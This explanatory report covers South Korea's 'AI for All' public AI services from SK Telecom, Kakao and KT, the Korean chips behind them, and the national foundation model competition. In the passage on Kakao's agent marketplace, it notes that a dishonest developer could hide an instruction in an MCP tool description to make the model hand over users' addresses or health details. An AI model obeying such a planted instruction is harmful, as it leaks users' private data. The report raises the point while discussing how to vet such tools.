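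The survey is weak evidence of national demand. SK Telecom asked only its own customers, who may trust it more than other people do, about a product it was about to launch. If the sample was random, the 84.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points for SK Telecom's subscribers. That margin does not account for how KT's and LG Uplus's customers might differ, or for any tendency of people interested in AI to answer more readily. Four-fifths of the respondents had already heard of AI for All, which may reflect such a tendency. Respondents also had not yet tried the service, and saying yes did not commit them to using it.

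The published results single out teenagers and people in their fifties but give no separate figure for people over 60, many of whom the telephone service is supposed to help. 홍's report does not say how SK Telecom reached its respondents. If the survey was online, it would have tended to miss people who find apps and websites difficult.

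## Kakao's service inside the KakaoTalk messenger

TokTok Baksa will open inside KakaoTalk, so the messenger's 48 million users will not have to install anything. Users will chat with a character called Boksimi (복심이). They can ask questions, keep track of errands and apply for things in the same conversation, as 김 reported on 2 December.

The service is still separate from the messenger. People will open it from KakaoTalk's friends tab or chat list, but it runs on a web page, which also works on a computer. Kim Se-woong, the Kakao vice-president who presented the plans in October, said the company chose this design mainly because it was easy to attach to KakaoTalk. Other front ends, such as Government24, could later use the same system.

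### From a question to a payment

TokTok Baksa would show users suggested questions on subjects such as welfare benefits and festivals. They could also type "tell me which welfare benefits suit me", an example that Yoo Yong-ha, who heads the product, gave at Kakao's developer conference. The service would explain what they could claim, taking account of where they live and their circumstances, according to 정 (2026), in *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"⋯카카오 '모두의 AI'로 생활 속 질문 '척척'*. Yoo also said that users would not need to know which tool to use or how to phrase a request perfectly (변 (2026), in *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표*). A chatbot with search would handle these requests, and this should be possible on 15 December.

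In September Kim Se-woong said Kakao wanted the agent to continue through the application until an older person actually received the benefit. 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스"* reported that if the agent could not finish at once, the service would send them a KakaoTalk notification or a text message about what to do next. This would be useful because an application may wait days for a missing document, and people forget about it once they have closed the chat.

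It is unclear how much of this will work at launch. The 2 December description includes applying for things, but Kim had promised only a basic chatbot at first, with as much agent function as Kakao could manage. The programme's specialised agents are not due until 2027. At launch, the woman will probably get a good explanation of her benefit and may be able to apply for a few kinds of support, but she will probably have to finish most applications elsewhere.

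If she then wants to book a restaurant or buy something, Kakao aims to let her search, book and pay in the same chat. Payment looks like the step least likely to be ready. In early September, none of the shopping agents from Kakao, Naver and the online retailer Gmarket handled payment yet, according to 박 (2026), in *지마켓도 ‘에이전틱 커머스’ 출사표…네이버·카카오와 다른점은*. Kakao expects users of Kanana Space, another assistant it is developing for KakaoTalk, to approve every payment and outgoing message themselves (정 (2026), in *카톡에 "업무 메시지 정리해줘" 요청하니 라이언이 "11시까지 회신해야"⋯12월 시범 운영*). TokTok Baksa will need a similar rule once it handles money.

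Kakao's trademark application of 19 November covers much more than the launch version is likely to do. It lists ordering goods, managing appointments, paying bills online, arranging mobile payments and giving tax advice, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 카카오표 모두의 AI, 상표명 '톡톡' 유력*. Companies often register a name for anything they might one day sell, so the list is better evidence of what Kakao hopes to offer than of when it will do so. Yoo has been more specific about 2027, when Kakao wants users to create their own agents by describing them. A user could ask for an agent that helps book health checks, then set its role, the order of its work and when it must ask for confirmation.

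### How an outside developer connects an agent

Kakao wants other companies to supply some of the specialised functions, as agents and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also use. MCP is a common format, so a developer can write one program, called an MCP server, to offer tools to any AI assistant that supports MCP, instead of writing a separate connection for each assistant.

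A company with a database of open health-check appointments at clinics, for example, could offer a tool called "find appointment" on its server, with a short description and a list of the details it needs, such as a district and a date. When a user asks for a check-up on Friday, the model reads the descriptions of the available tools, selects this one and fills in the details. The assistant's software sends the request to the company's server, which searches the database and returns the open times. The model then uses these to write a reply. The company can keep the database on its own computers and does not have to adapt it to a particular model.

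PlayMCP is Kakao's open platform for such servers. Kakao began a trial in August 2025 to connect AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude to KakaoTalk, its calendar, its maps and other services. The number of publicly registered servers rose from 15 in September 2025 to 468 a year later (변, 2026, *카카오 '플레이MCP' 서버 1년 새 31배 늘었다…에이전트 생태계 확장*). They received an average of 109,325 calls a day, or about 230 per server. Some of those calls were tests, so PlayMCP still looks more like a developer platform than a mass-market service.

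A few tools have already moved from PlayMCP into KakaoTalk. Kakao added servers for school meals and school timetables to the version of ChatGPT it offers in the messenger. By July that version was also connected to 21 services, including the fashion shop Musinsa and the property site Zigbang, according to 변 (2026), in *카카오톡, 외부 연동 확장…'에이전트 AI 플랫폼' 전환 속도*. Looking up a school menu is easy because the tool only needs public information, while an agent that applies for a benefit must also establish who the user is, obtain her consent and deal with a rejected form.

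The public is supposed to find such tools in the agent marketplace, which opened on 4 December, eleven days before the planned launch of AI for All (박 (2026), in *마켓플레이스에 국민 서비스까지…'AI 에이전트' 생태계 구현 본격화*). The marketplace is a separate science ministry project that Kakao is carrying out with its affiliate Kakao Enterprise until December 2027. Its budget is about 11 billion won of public and private money, according to 박 (2026), in *카카오, 과기정통부 'AI 에이전트 마켓플레이스 개발 사업' 선정*.

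The clinic company could develop its agent with the marketplace's AI Builder, try it out and submit it for inspection. Kakao plans a security review and a test in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty agent cannot damage real systems. It also plans controls on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as facts. Once the agent is listed, a user can describe what she needs in ordinary words, and the marketplace recommends an agent and lets her try it first. The company can see how much people use its agent, and Kakao intends to handle the payments.

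Inspecting an MCP server once is not enough, because it usually runs on the developer's own computers and can change after approval. The model also reads tool descriptions as text, so a dishonest developer could add an instruction to send over the user's address or health details. Kakao plans to keep checking agents after it lists them, and Kim said its vetting should stop them from using personal data without permission. Agents that work together will be harder to check, since two of them may each behave well in a sandbox but cause a problem when combined.

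TokTok Baksa may not be able to use all the marketplace's agents on 15 December, even with the marketplace open. In late November, NIPA was still only planning to open AI for All to outside agent companies, according to 최 and 윤. Lee (2026) reported in *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface* that Kakao plans to add a space for reaching agents to KakaoTalk in the first half of 2027.

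### What Kakao and LG each contribute

Kakao leads the consortium, but the LG group supplies much of the technology behind the service. The table combines the division of work that 서 described in September with the member list in 안 and 정 (2026), *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*.

| Member | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Kakao | Plans, develops and runs the service, and provides access through KakaoTalk |
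| LG AI Research | Develops and adapts Korean AI models |
| LG Uplus | Telephone version, and joint operation of the models and GPUs |
| LG Electronics | Access through household appliances |
| LG CNS | Links to public data and government systems |
| Shinhan Bank | Specialist partner in finance |
| Seoul National University Hospital and Lunit, which develops medical AI | Specialist partners in health |

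The September plan was to use two of Kakao's Kanana models and two of LG's EXAONE models. If the ministry measures the share by number of models, half would come from a company other than the applicant, well above the required 30 per cent.

LG CNS may have the most important job in the early months, because Kim has named public services as this year's main focus and those depend on LG CNS's links to government systems. Finance and health services can come later. LG Uplus and Kakao also plan to launch a "light" version of the telephone service before the end of 2026, then expand it in stages. They have not said what the light version will leave out, so it is hard to compare with SK Telecom's service.

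By October the team had 15 consortium members and 19 others in a looser alliance. Kim said the team formed the alliance because the terms of the government's call made it difficult for companies with impaired capital to join a consortium formally. A company's capital is impaired when losses have eaten into the money its shareholders paid in. Many young companies are in that position because they spend heavily before they earn much. The rule protects the programme from partners that might go bankrupt, but it also means that some start-ups can take part only on terms they agree with Kakao.

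### How far KakaoTalk's audience will help

Kakao wants 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027. The first target is only about a tenth of KakaoTalk's users, but a launch on 15 December leaves 17 days to reach it. Kim told 정 that Korean mobile services rarely grow unless they pass 1 million users early. He based the 5 million target partly on how quickly the payment service Kakao Pay grew when it started inside KakaoTalk, and admitted that the target also reflected what the company felt it had to achieve.

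The target is plausible if Kakao gives the service a prominent place in the app, as Kim said it would around the end of the year. Many people will probably open it once out of curiosity, and each will count as a monthly user. Yoo said the trial would check whether people came back, which is a better measure. But at the ministry's planning ratio of 5,000 daily users per GPU, 128 state chips could serve 5 million monthly users only if they used the service an average of about four days a month, or about eight days with 256 chips.

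TokTok Baksa will be one of several AI services in KakaoTalk. The messenger already offers ChatGPT, an assistant called Kanana in KakaoTalk, and the AI assistant that Kakao runs with the interior ministry. Kanana Space is due to begin a closed trial in December. A user who wants help with a form may not know which one to use.

### Public money and a dominant messenger

Kakao Pay's early growth inside KakaoTalk supports Kakao's forecast but also shows why a competitor might object to the programme. The owner of a messenger that nearly everyone uses can bring customers to a new business far more easily than a company that has to find them one by one. AI for All adds to that advantage by providing free chips, money for running costs from 2027 and a government brand.

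김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 카카오 "익숙한 메신저로 국민 AI 장벽 낮춘다…외부 에이전트 결합"* reported hopes in the industry that the GPU support would strengthen Kakao's own models and services as well as AI for All. This could happen without any misuse of the chips, because Kakao will learn from running its models for a large public and can use what it learns elsewhere. It also has a strong commercial reason to do so. KakaoAI, the company that would focus on KakaoTalk and AI after a planned corporate split, is aiming for about 1 trillion won of AI revenue in 2030, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카톡에 말하면 라이언 AI가 대답⋯12월 제한적으로 시범 운영*.

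The chips alone are a fairly weak reason for concern. SK Telecom and KT receive the same kind of support, so Kakao gains little advantage over them, although it does gain one over companies outside the programme. KakaoTalk was also dominant long before AI for All, and leaving it out would have made it harder to reach people who will never download a new AI app.

The marketplace gives Kakao more lasting power. When a user describes what she wants, the order of the marketplace's recommendations may decide which company gets her business. Kakao runs the marketplace, but it also runs maps, a calendar and a payment service that an outside agent might compete with. A start-up would have to trust Kakao to rank its agent fairly against Kakao's own.

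Kakao presents the marketplace as open. It has promised a structure that is not tied to one cloud or AI model, and says start-ups will be able to distribute their agents and find users there. MCP supports this openness because the clinic company could offer the same server to ChatGPT or another Korean assistant. But using MCP does not guarantee a good place in the recommendations. Smartphone app stores also let anyone submit an app, but the store's owner still sets the terms. Kim's idea of putting Government24 in front of the system would make KakaoTalk less essential, but it would also make a state portal depend on Kakao's agent platform.

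The ministry can still influence this, since it helps fund both AI for All and the marketplace. It could make Kakao publish its ranking rules, put its own agents through the same tests as everyone else's and account separately for its use of the state's chips.

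## KT's service inside a search portal, shopping sites and television

KT has no messenger to match KakaoTalk, so it plans to put its AI into services that people already use. Ieum Cube ("ieum" is Korean for a joint or connection) will have its own app and website. Under KT's "Ieum Inside" plan, the same AI will also appear on the Daum portal, the price-comparison site Danawa, the fashion shop Musinsa, the property site Zigbang and Genie TV, KT's television service.

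The consortium has 17 members, according to Telecompaper's *KT consortium plans December launch for integrated AI service* (2026). Eight run services for the public, including the educational broadcaster EBS and the payment company BC Card. The others, apart from KT, supply AI models, software or chips.

### Two ways into the same AI

Ieum Cube will call outside services from its own app, as AI assistants usually do, but KT's partners will also be able to call the AI from their own pages. KT gives them a software development kit, which is ready-made code for adding a "bubble" button for the AI. Companies outside the consortium can reportedly apply for the kit too.

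KT's main example is a shopper looking at window air conditioners on Danawa. When she presses the button, the AI asks where she wants to install one, compares products that are available to buy, and takes her through to the purchase, according to 이 (2026), in *앱 설치 없이 포털·쇼핑서 바로 쓴다"…KT, 대국민 AI '이음' 승부수*. At a seminar in October, KT showed a comparison of prices, power consumption and main functions. KT argued, as 김 reported, that people who get a recommendation from an ordinary chatbot still have to look up the real price in a shop.

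The button keeps shoppers on Danawa's site and lets KT gain users without persuading them to install an app. The AI also starts with some idea of what they want, because they have already searched for it.

Calling partners' services from the AI is less distinctive, since the version of ChatGPT in KakaoTalk already connects to Musinsa and Zigbang. KT hopes to go further by connecting its AI to partners' databases in addition to using the Model Context Protocol. An ordinary tool handles only the kinds of request its developer planned for, whereas an AI with access to the database could combine search conditions more freely. KT would need each partner's permission for this, and a fault could expose more data.

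### A flat search that begins on Zigbang

KT has described most of the steps in this example, but only separately. A young office worker looking at flats on Zigbang opens the AI there and gives her budget and the longest commute she would accept. The AI suggests areas and apartment complexes, with local amenities, recent sale prices and current market prices, according to 박 (2026), in *말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출격*.

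That evening she opens Ieum Cube on her computer and asks whether she qualifies for her district's rent support for young people. A small model identifies her request, and a stronger one finds the official notice, reads the attached documents and checks the conditions. The AI then lists the steps and the papers she needs. At first, the service will explain how to complete the form but will not fill it in, because KT wants to limit the risk of leaking personal data. Later, Ieum Cube could alert her when a flat she likes has a new sale price or listing.

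Continuing her Zigbang search on her computer depends on her accounts. Ieum Cube will start with Daum accounts, and KT is working on linking them to partners' accounts so that people do not have to sign in repeatedly. Without that link, the AI may not recognise her from Zigbang, and she would have to explain everything again.

It is also uncertain which partner sites will have the button on 15 December. On 2 December the science ministry promised information on property and shopping, but KT can offer this in its own app, without the button on partner sites. In October KT was still connecting Musinsa and Zigbang, and it planned to add more of its partners' technology and services after the launch.

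### More contact points than people

KT says its partners have more than 60 million points of contact with the public, which is more than the country's population. *KT, 6000만 생활 접점에 '모두의 AI' 심는다* (박, 2026) explains that KT added up the contacts of its partners' digital and everyday services. Someone who reads the news on Daum, buys clothes from Musinsa and looks for a flat on Zigbang therefore counts three times. If the average person were counted three times, the 60 million contacts would represent 20 million people.

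KT has not published the figures behind the total. Lee Jin-hyung, head of the KT division responsible for the service, has said that Daum has 48 million accounts. If KT included all of them, they make up about four-fifths of the total. Counting accounts also overstates the number of users, since some people have several accounts and others stopped using theirs years ago. Kakao's 48 million is better evidence of reach because it refers to the users of a single app.

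Even a fully accurate count would measure only how many people might see the button. KT may not want all of them to press it at once, because its state-supplied chips could serve only 1 or 2 per cent of 60 million people a day.

For people who would not find the button useful, KT plans to offer demonstrations and lessons through its shops and its IT Supporters, who teach people to use digital services. The AI is also due to have large text, a simple mode, voice input and output, and support for several languages.

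### Asking a television

Television could suit people who rarely use a computer, particularly if they can speak to the AI and read its answers on a large screen. KT's Genie TV already has some AI functions. In July, KT added AI-generated videos about local policies and events to a service that uses the location of the set-top box (which connects the television to KT's network), according to Telecompaper's *KT launches AI-powered local information service on Genie TV*. A newer box has an agent that finds programmes by plot, cast or mood and answers questions about them, according to Telecompaper's *KT launches AI-powered Genie TV Set-top Box A2*.

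Ieum Cube would extend this from programmes and local news to general questions. KT has not explained how it will adapt its personal functions to a screen the whole family shares. If the television uses a grandson's account, his grandmother may get answers based on his interests. A notice about her benefits could also appear while visitors are in the room. Separate profiles would help, but she would have to choose hers before asking a question. The simplest version, without personal memory, may be best for television.

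The ministry has said only that KT plans to make the service available on televisions. It has not said which set-top boxes will work or whether customers of other television providers will get access.

### Telling people about benefits before they ask

KT also wants to tell people about public benefits they have not asked about. This could be more useful than better search, because people rarely search for benefits they have never heard of. KT would select benefits by age, district and stage of life, and give public services their own tab next to a personal one. Saltlux, a consortium member that has worked on the state's notification service Gukmin Biseo (국민비서), is to connect the government's information and systems.

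The service has to compare the information it has about a user with the conditions of each benefit. Age and district are fairly easy to check, but rent support may also depend on income, savings and who else lives in the household, which the user may never have mentioned. Unless official records confirm these details, KT can only tell users that they may qualify. A mistaken notice could lead someone to spend an evening on unnecessary paperwork, and users may never find out about a benefit the AI overlooks.

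KT's plans for small businesses raise a similar problem. In its August example, a shopkeeper asks why her sales have fallen and what support she can get. The AI suggests possible causes based on market and consumer spending data, then looks for suitable support schemes and explains how to apply. Such general data might show a drop in spending across the district, but not causes specific to her business, such as her best cook leaving.

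The timing is not entirely clear. In October KT said the December version would include personalised alerts. It showed a video in which the AI reminds a self-employed delivery worker that his vehicle needs an inspection, finds a nearby test centre, helps him book and adds the appointment to his calendar. NIPA is leaving its specialised benefit agents until 2027, so the December version will probably offer simple reminders, with fuller benefit checks coming later.

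### The Korean suppliers

KT runs models from several companies through its own platform, Token Factory. The table combines the roles KT described in September and October with the infrastructure roles 박 (2026) reported in *KT, 모두의AI에 국산 AI 풀스택 결집…리벨리온·업스테이지 등 참여*.

| Supplier | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Upstage | Solar Pro 4 for difficult reasoning and agent tasks, and Solar Mini 4 for everyday questions |
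| Motif Technologies | Motif model for very long texts |
| KT | Mi:dm model for mixed media, such as images with text, and for use on Korean chips |
| Saltlux | Luxia model for public services |
| NC AI | Varco model for 3D content and sound |
| Rebellions | AI chips |
| Lablup | Software for managing computing resources |
| VESSL AI | Platform for developing and running AI |

Upstage supplies the main models. Like Motif, it has taken part in the national foundation model project. Solar Mini 4 has 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is meant to answer simple questions quickly. Solar Pro 4 was handling more than 70 billion tokens a day within a week of being connected to a global agent service, so Upstage has some experience with heavy use.

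Besides routing requests, Token Factory separates reading a question from writing the answer. A model can read much of a question at once but must write its answer token by token, so the two stages make different demands on the chips. KT expects this separation to raise the number of tokens processed per minute by about 31 per cent. It also plans to shorten the text given to the models, by up to 80 per cent in some cases. That saves computing time, but a careless summary of a benefit notice could leave out an important condition.

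Lee Jin-hyung says these methods would let 100 GPUs do the work of 121. A KT team leader separately put the saving at 16 to 20 per cent of tokens. The claims are consistent, because cutting tokens per request by about 17 per cent would let the same chips handle 21 per cent more requests. With 128 GPUs, the gain would equal about 27 extra chips, or another 135,000 daily users at the ministry's ratio, unless that ratio already assumes similar savings. KT has not yet shown that it can do this in a public service.

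### How much will run on Korean chips?

Rebellions designs neural processing units (NPUs), chips made specifically for AI calculations. They are less versatile than GPUs but can be more efficient at suitable work. KT plans to use a cluster of them for its service but has not said how many chips the cluster will contain or what share of requests it will handle.

There is good evidence that Rebellions' chips work outside the laboratory. KT's cloud company launched an NPU service for public bodies in June (한, 2026, *KT클라우드, 공공 전용 NPU 시장 연다…리벨리온 기반 첫 상용화*). In July, Rebellions ran SK Telecom's very large A.X K1 model on its servers (전, 2026, *리벨리온, SKT 초거대 AI 'A.X K1' 서버 구동 성공…국산 NPU 기술력 입증*). KT then began selling companies a server that runs its Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro model on a Rebellions chip (The Korea Times, 2026, *KT puts Korean AI chips, language model into one enterprise server*).

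The best indication of scale comes from KT's competitor SK Telecom. 권 (2026) reports in *리벨리온 AI칩, SKT 서비스 4곳에 확대…하루 1400만건 처리* that Rebellions chips handle about 14 million tasks and more than 4 billion tokens a day in four SK Telecom services. At the ministry's ratio, 128 GPUs can serve 640,000 people a day. If each of them asked Ieum Cube ten questions and got 500-token answers, the models would generate 3.2 billion tokens. That volume is similar, but SK Telecom uses the chips for short, narrow tasks, such as one-line call summaries and scam message detection, which average fewer than 300 tokens. A conversation that involves search and several steps of reasoning is harder.

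Most of KT's traffic will probably run on Nvidia chips at first, because Solar will answer most questions and Lee has assigned work on Korean chips to KT's own model. The programme's rules do not require more use of Korean chips, since the 80 per cent minimum applies to models.

KT also has a financial reason to use Rebellions' chips. KT Group invested 33.5 billion won in the company in 2022 and another 33 billion won in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Group invests 33 billion KRW in Rebellion to strengthen AI competitiveness*. The chips may still be a good choice, but the investment is a reason to ask KT for figures on their speed and cost, beyond the fact that they are Korean.

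### Which partner gets the sale?

On Danawa, a shopper can sort dozens of air conditioners by price. The AI may recommend only three, so its selection matters more. KT has announced no rule for ranking its partners' products or for labelling offers that partners pay to promote.

Recommendations could be one-sided even without paid promotion. If Zigbang is the only property site connected to Ieum Cube, the AI may miss a cheaper flat listed elsewhere. Users might reasonably think a general assistant with a government brand had searched the whole market, which they wouldn't expect of Zigbang itself.

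As of September, five to seven more companies had asked to become KT partners, including some in finance and in hotel and restaurant bookings. When two partners offer the same hotel room, KT will have to decide which one the AI shows first. Cancellation terms and reliability matter as well as price, which makes the choice harder.

KT says it is concentrating on adding partners for now, not on charging users. The sources of income it is considering include credits, paid agents for professional work and, if the government allows it, premium agents for the public. It also plans a work assistant for computers in the first half of 2027. 이 does not list sales commissions among the options, but adopting them would give KT a reason to favour the partner that pays most.

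Personalisation will make favouritism harder to detect. Two shoppers may get different recommendations because one has a smaller room or because a partner has paid for a better position, and neither shopper can tell which from the answer alone. KT could make this clearer by naming the shops the AI searched, marking paid offers and explaining the ranking. Shoppers on Danawa can compare the AI's three choices with the site's own list, but someone who asks through a television may hear only those three.

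## The domestic models and the state competition behind them

Five developers that have competed in the national foundation model project are also supplying models for AI for All. SK Telecom uses its own, LG AI Research supplies Kakao's team, and Upstage, Motif Technologies and NC AI supply KT's. The science ministry runs the project separately, as a competition to develop the best Korean foundation model. At least half of each AI for All service's mix of models must meet the project's standard.

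### Five teams and a moving target

The government launched the competition in June 2025 with a target of reaching at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Of the 15 applicants, ten reached a round of presentations (Inven Global, *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*). On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose teams led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI.

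The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that the two winners would get extra resources throughout 2027 to build larger models.

The target is hard to reach because the leading models keep improving. If a Korean developer takes six months to reach 95 per cent of the best model's performance, a newer model may by then have put it well below that mark. The ministry therefore revises its criteria every six months and calls the competition a "moving target" (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*). Even so, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards.

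### The January cut and a borrowed component

In the first round, benchmark tests counted for 40 per cent of the score, expert review for 35 per cent and user trials for 25 per cent. The ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research came first overall and, according to Digital Today, also led all three sets of benchmarks.

The ministry then dropped two teams instead of one. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but was dropped because its model contained a vision encoder from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. A vision encoder turns a picture, such as a photo of an electricity bill, into numbers that a language model can use to answer questions about it, such as why the bill is so high.

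Naver had already admitted using the encoder. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, cited an analysis that found Naver's encoder 99.51 per cent similar to Qwen's. The dispute was therefore about whether one foreign component mattered. SemiAnalysis, which also mentions an audio encoder from Qwen, noted in Naver's defence that encoders are separate neural networks. On this view, Naver had developed the language model, which was the most important part, and had only attached an existing tool to it.

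The ministry disagreed. Its guidance defined a domestic model as one whose developer carries out every step from design to pre-training, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. A foreign model with some additional training does not qualify. Naver had not carried out every step, though its language model was not a foreign model of that kind. Venture Square reported that the ministry considered technical, policy and ethical questions before finding that the model did not meet the standard.

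Naver could have anticipated this, since the ministry and NIPA had discussed the criteria with all five teams in advance. But an all-or-nothing rule was a blunt way to deal with one component. The ministry seems to have recognised this, because it considered a graded standard for the second round, with points for work done from scratch (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*, 2026). Under a points system, the assessors could have marked Naver down for the encoder and still compared the rest of its model with the others.

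The ministry had removed two teams, so it invited applications for one more place. The eliminated teams could apply, but Naver Cloud said it was not considering reapplying, according to Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*. The place went to the start-up Motif Technologies.

### Why Motif lost its place

On 18 August the ministry kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in the competition and dropped Motif. The scoring weights were the same as in January. The table gives the results for all four teams, from *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

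| Assessment | Points available | Average score | Gap between best and worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert review | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User trials | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

The user trials carried the fewest points but separated the teams most. A team with the best benchmark results could gain at most 4 points on any competitor from them, but could lose up to 7.4 points in the other two assessments. SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points, Upstage with 69.9, LG AI Research with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8 (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). Motif missed the last place by 3.2 points, and the three teams that advanced were within 1.6 points of each other.

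The decision was controversial because Motif 3 had ranked highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international comparison of AI models. The ministry itself said Motif's model was tenth in the world and the best from any country other than the United States and China. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, praised its technology but said it had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability.

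The ministry's choice is defensible. A state that wants companies and public offices to use Korean models should care whether people find them useful, and the ministry says that it agreed the criteria with the four teams and that none objected. But the criteria fit the project's original target less well, because that target, 95 per cent of leading performance, measures capability. The criteria also favoured companies with an existing business. The ministry gave SK Telecom credit for using its model in large commercial services, and Upstage credit for connecting its model to the Daum portal and working with the chip designer FuriosaAI. A start-up that joined halfway through had less time to arrange anything similar.

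The ministry made the dispute worse by at first withholding each team's scores. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reported the complaints that followed. The ministry published the details on 27 August in response to Motif's concerns.

The next day the state chose KT's team for AI for All, with Motif as one of the suppliers. The two decisions are compatible because the state was using the competition to decide whose next model to support, while KT needs a model now that is good at handling very long texts, and it wants Motif's for that work.

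The state is providing the three remaining teams with about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half. The ministry now expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

### Why a model uses only part of itself

All four models from the second round are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

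| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts chosen per layer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion (4.8%) | 8 of 256 | From scratch |
| LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion (4.9%) | 8 of 256 | LG's earlier K-EXAONE |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion (6%) | 8 of 320 | 2.3% from Upstage's earlier model |
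| Motif Technologies' Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion (4.2%) | 8 of 384 | From scratch |

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. A conventional, "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router in each of these layers scores them for each token. The eight experts with the best scores process the token, the layer combines their results, and the next layer's router chooses again. All four models also have one shared expert in these layers that processes every token. Training determines what each expert does, and the division rarely follows subjects such as law or medicine.

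Motif 3 uses eight of its 384 experts for each token, or about 2 per cent. The active share of the whole model is about twice as high because some parts, such as the attention layers that relate a token to earlier text, process every token.

The amount of calculation depends mainly on the active parameters, while the total number of parameters roughly determines how much the model can store. A.X K2 therefore needs about one twenty-first as much calculation as a dense model of the same size, so the same chips can serve many more AI for All users.

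The design does not save memory in the same way. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so the operator must keep them all loaded. K-EXAONE 2.0 takes up 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* gives instructions for running one copy across 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That would be a large share of the hardware for a team with 128 GPUs, even if they are the newer B200s. Kakao plans to use two EXAONE models, but these could be smaller ones. Operators can also save memory by storing each parameter less precisely. SK Telecom found that a version of A.X K2 with four bits per parameter stayed within one point of the accuracy of an eight-bit version, which takes about twice the memory.

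Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to train. If the router happens to choose a few experts more often early on, those experts get more training and improve, so the router chooses them even more while the others learn almost nothing. Motif Technologies dealt with this by adding random noise to the router's choices early in training, favouring underused experts and penalising uneven use of the experts, according to *Motif 3* (2026).

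### How the developers trained their models

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 for about 70 days on 512 B200 chips, as many as the state is supplying to all three AI for All teams this year. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than the company had the computing time to use. It kept about 8.2 trillion and saved the most difficult material for the later stages of training. The selected web text included about 3.9 trillion tokens of English, mainly from a collection published by Nvidia, and 1.2 trillion of Korean, which SK Telecom gathered itself. The model's vocabulary also covers Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

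For long texts, SK Telecom adopted a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which each token draws on only the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions, or 1.6 per cent of a text at the model's normal maximum length. Users can choose whether the model reasons at length or answers immediately. The quicker mode would suit SK Telecom's telephone service.

LG AI Research built its second-round model by enlarging its first-round model, K-EXAONE, which had 236 billion parameters. It added layers, made them wider, and then continued training. *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this upcycling and contrasts it with training from scratch. The enlarged model supports ten languages: Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese, Vietnamese, French, Italian, Polish and Portuguese.

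Upstage reused much less of its first-round model, which had 102 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). It changed the design so much that only 5.7 billion parameters still fitted the new model, mostly the ones that represent words and some of the attention layers. In a test on a slightly smaller model, reusing these parameters cut the number of tokens needed to reach a certain level of accuracy early in training from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. However, the difference of about 9 billion tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 12 trillion on which Upstage trained the final model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit lasted.

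More than 80 per cent of the main training mixture for Solar Open 2 was English, and 60 per cent was synthetic (generated by software), according to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The model can still process Korean efficiently because Upstage designed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with Korean in mind. Foreign models' tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text. Using fewer tokens makes answers faster and reduces computation.

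Motif gained a similar advantage by letting a single token cover several words. On a sample of Korean Wikipedia, its tokenizer needed about 31 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-4o's. Motif trained its model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, with extra Korean, legal and financial material. The training data run up to March 2026, while LG says K-EXAONE 2.0's knowledge ends in the second quarter of 2025.

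LG has released K-EXAONE 2.0 under the Apache 2.0 licence and Motif its model under the MIT licence, according to Motif Technologies' developer page, *Motif 3*. Both licences let other companies run, change and commercially use the models. KT could therefore keep using Motif 3 even if Motif got no further state support. SK Telecom has also published A.X K2.

Kakao and KT also have their own models. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a paper on a Korean web-browsing test, cites a Kakao model called kanana-2-30b-a3b. By the usual naming convention, it has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it is far smaller than the competition models and should be much cheaper to run. KT presents its Mi:dm 2.0 as a bilingual model centred on Korea.

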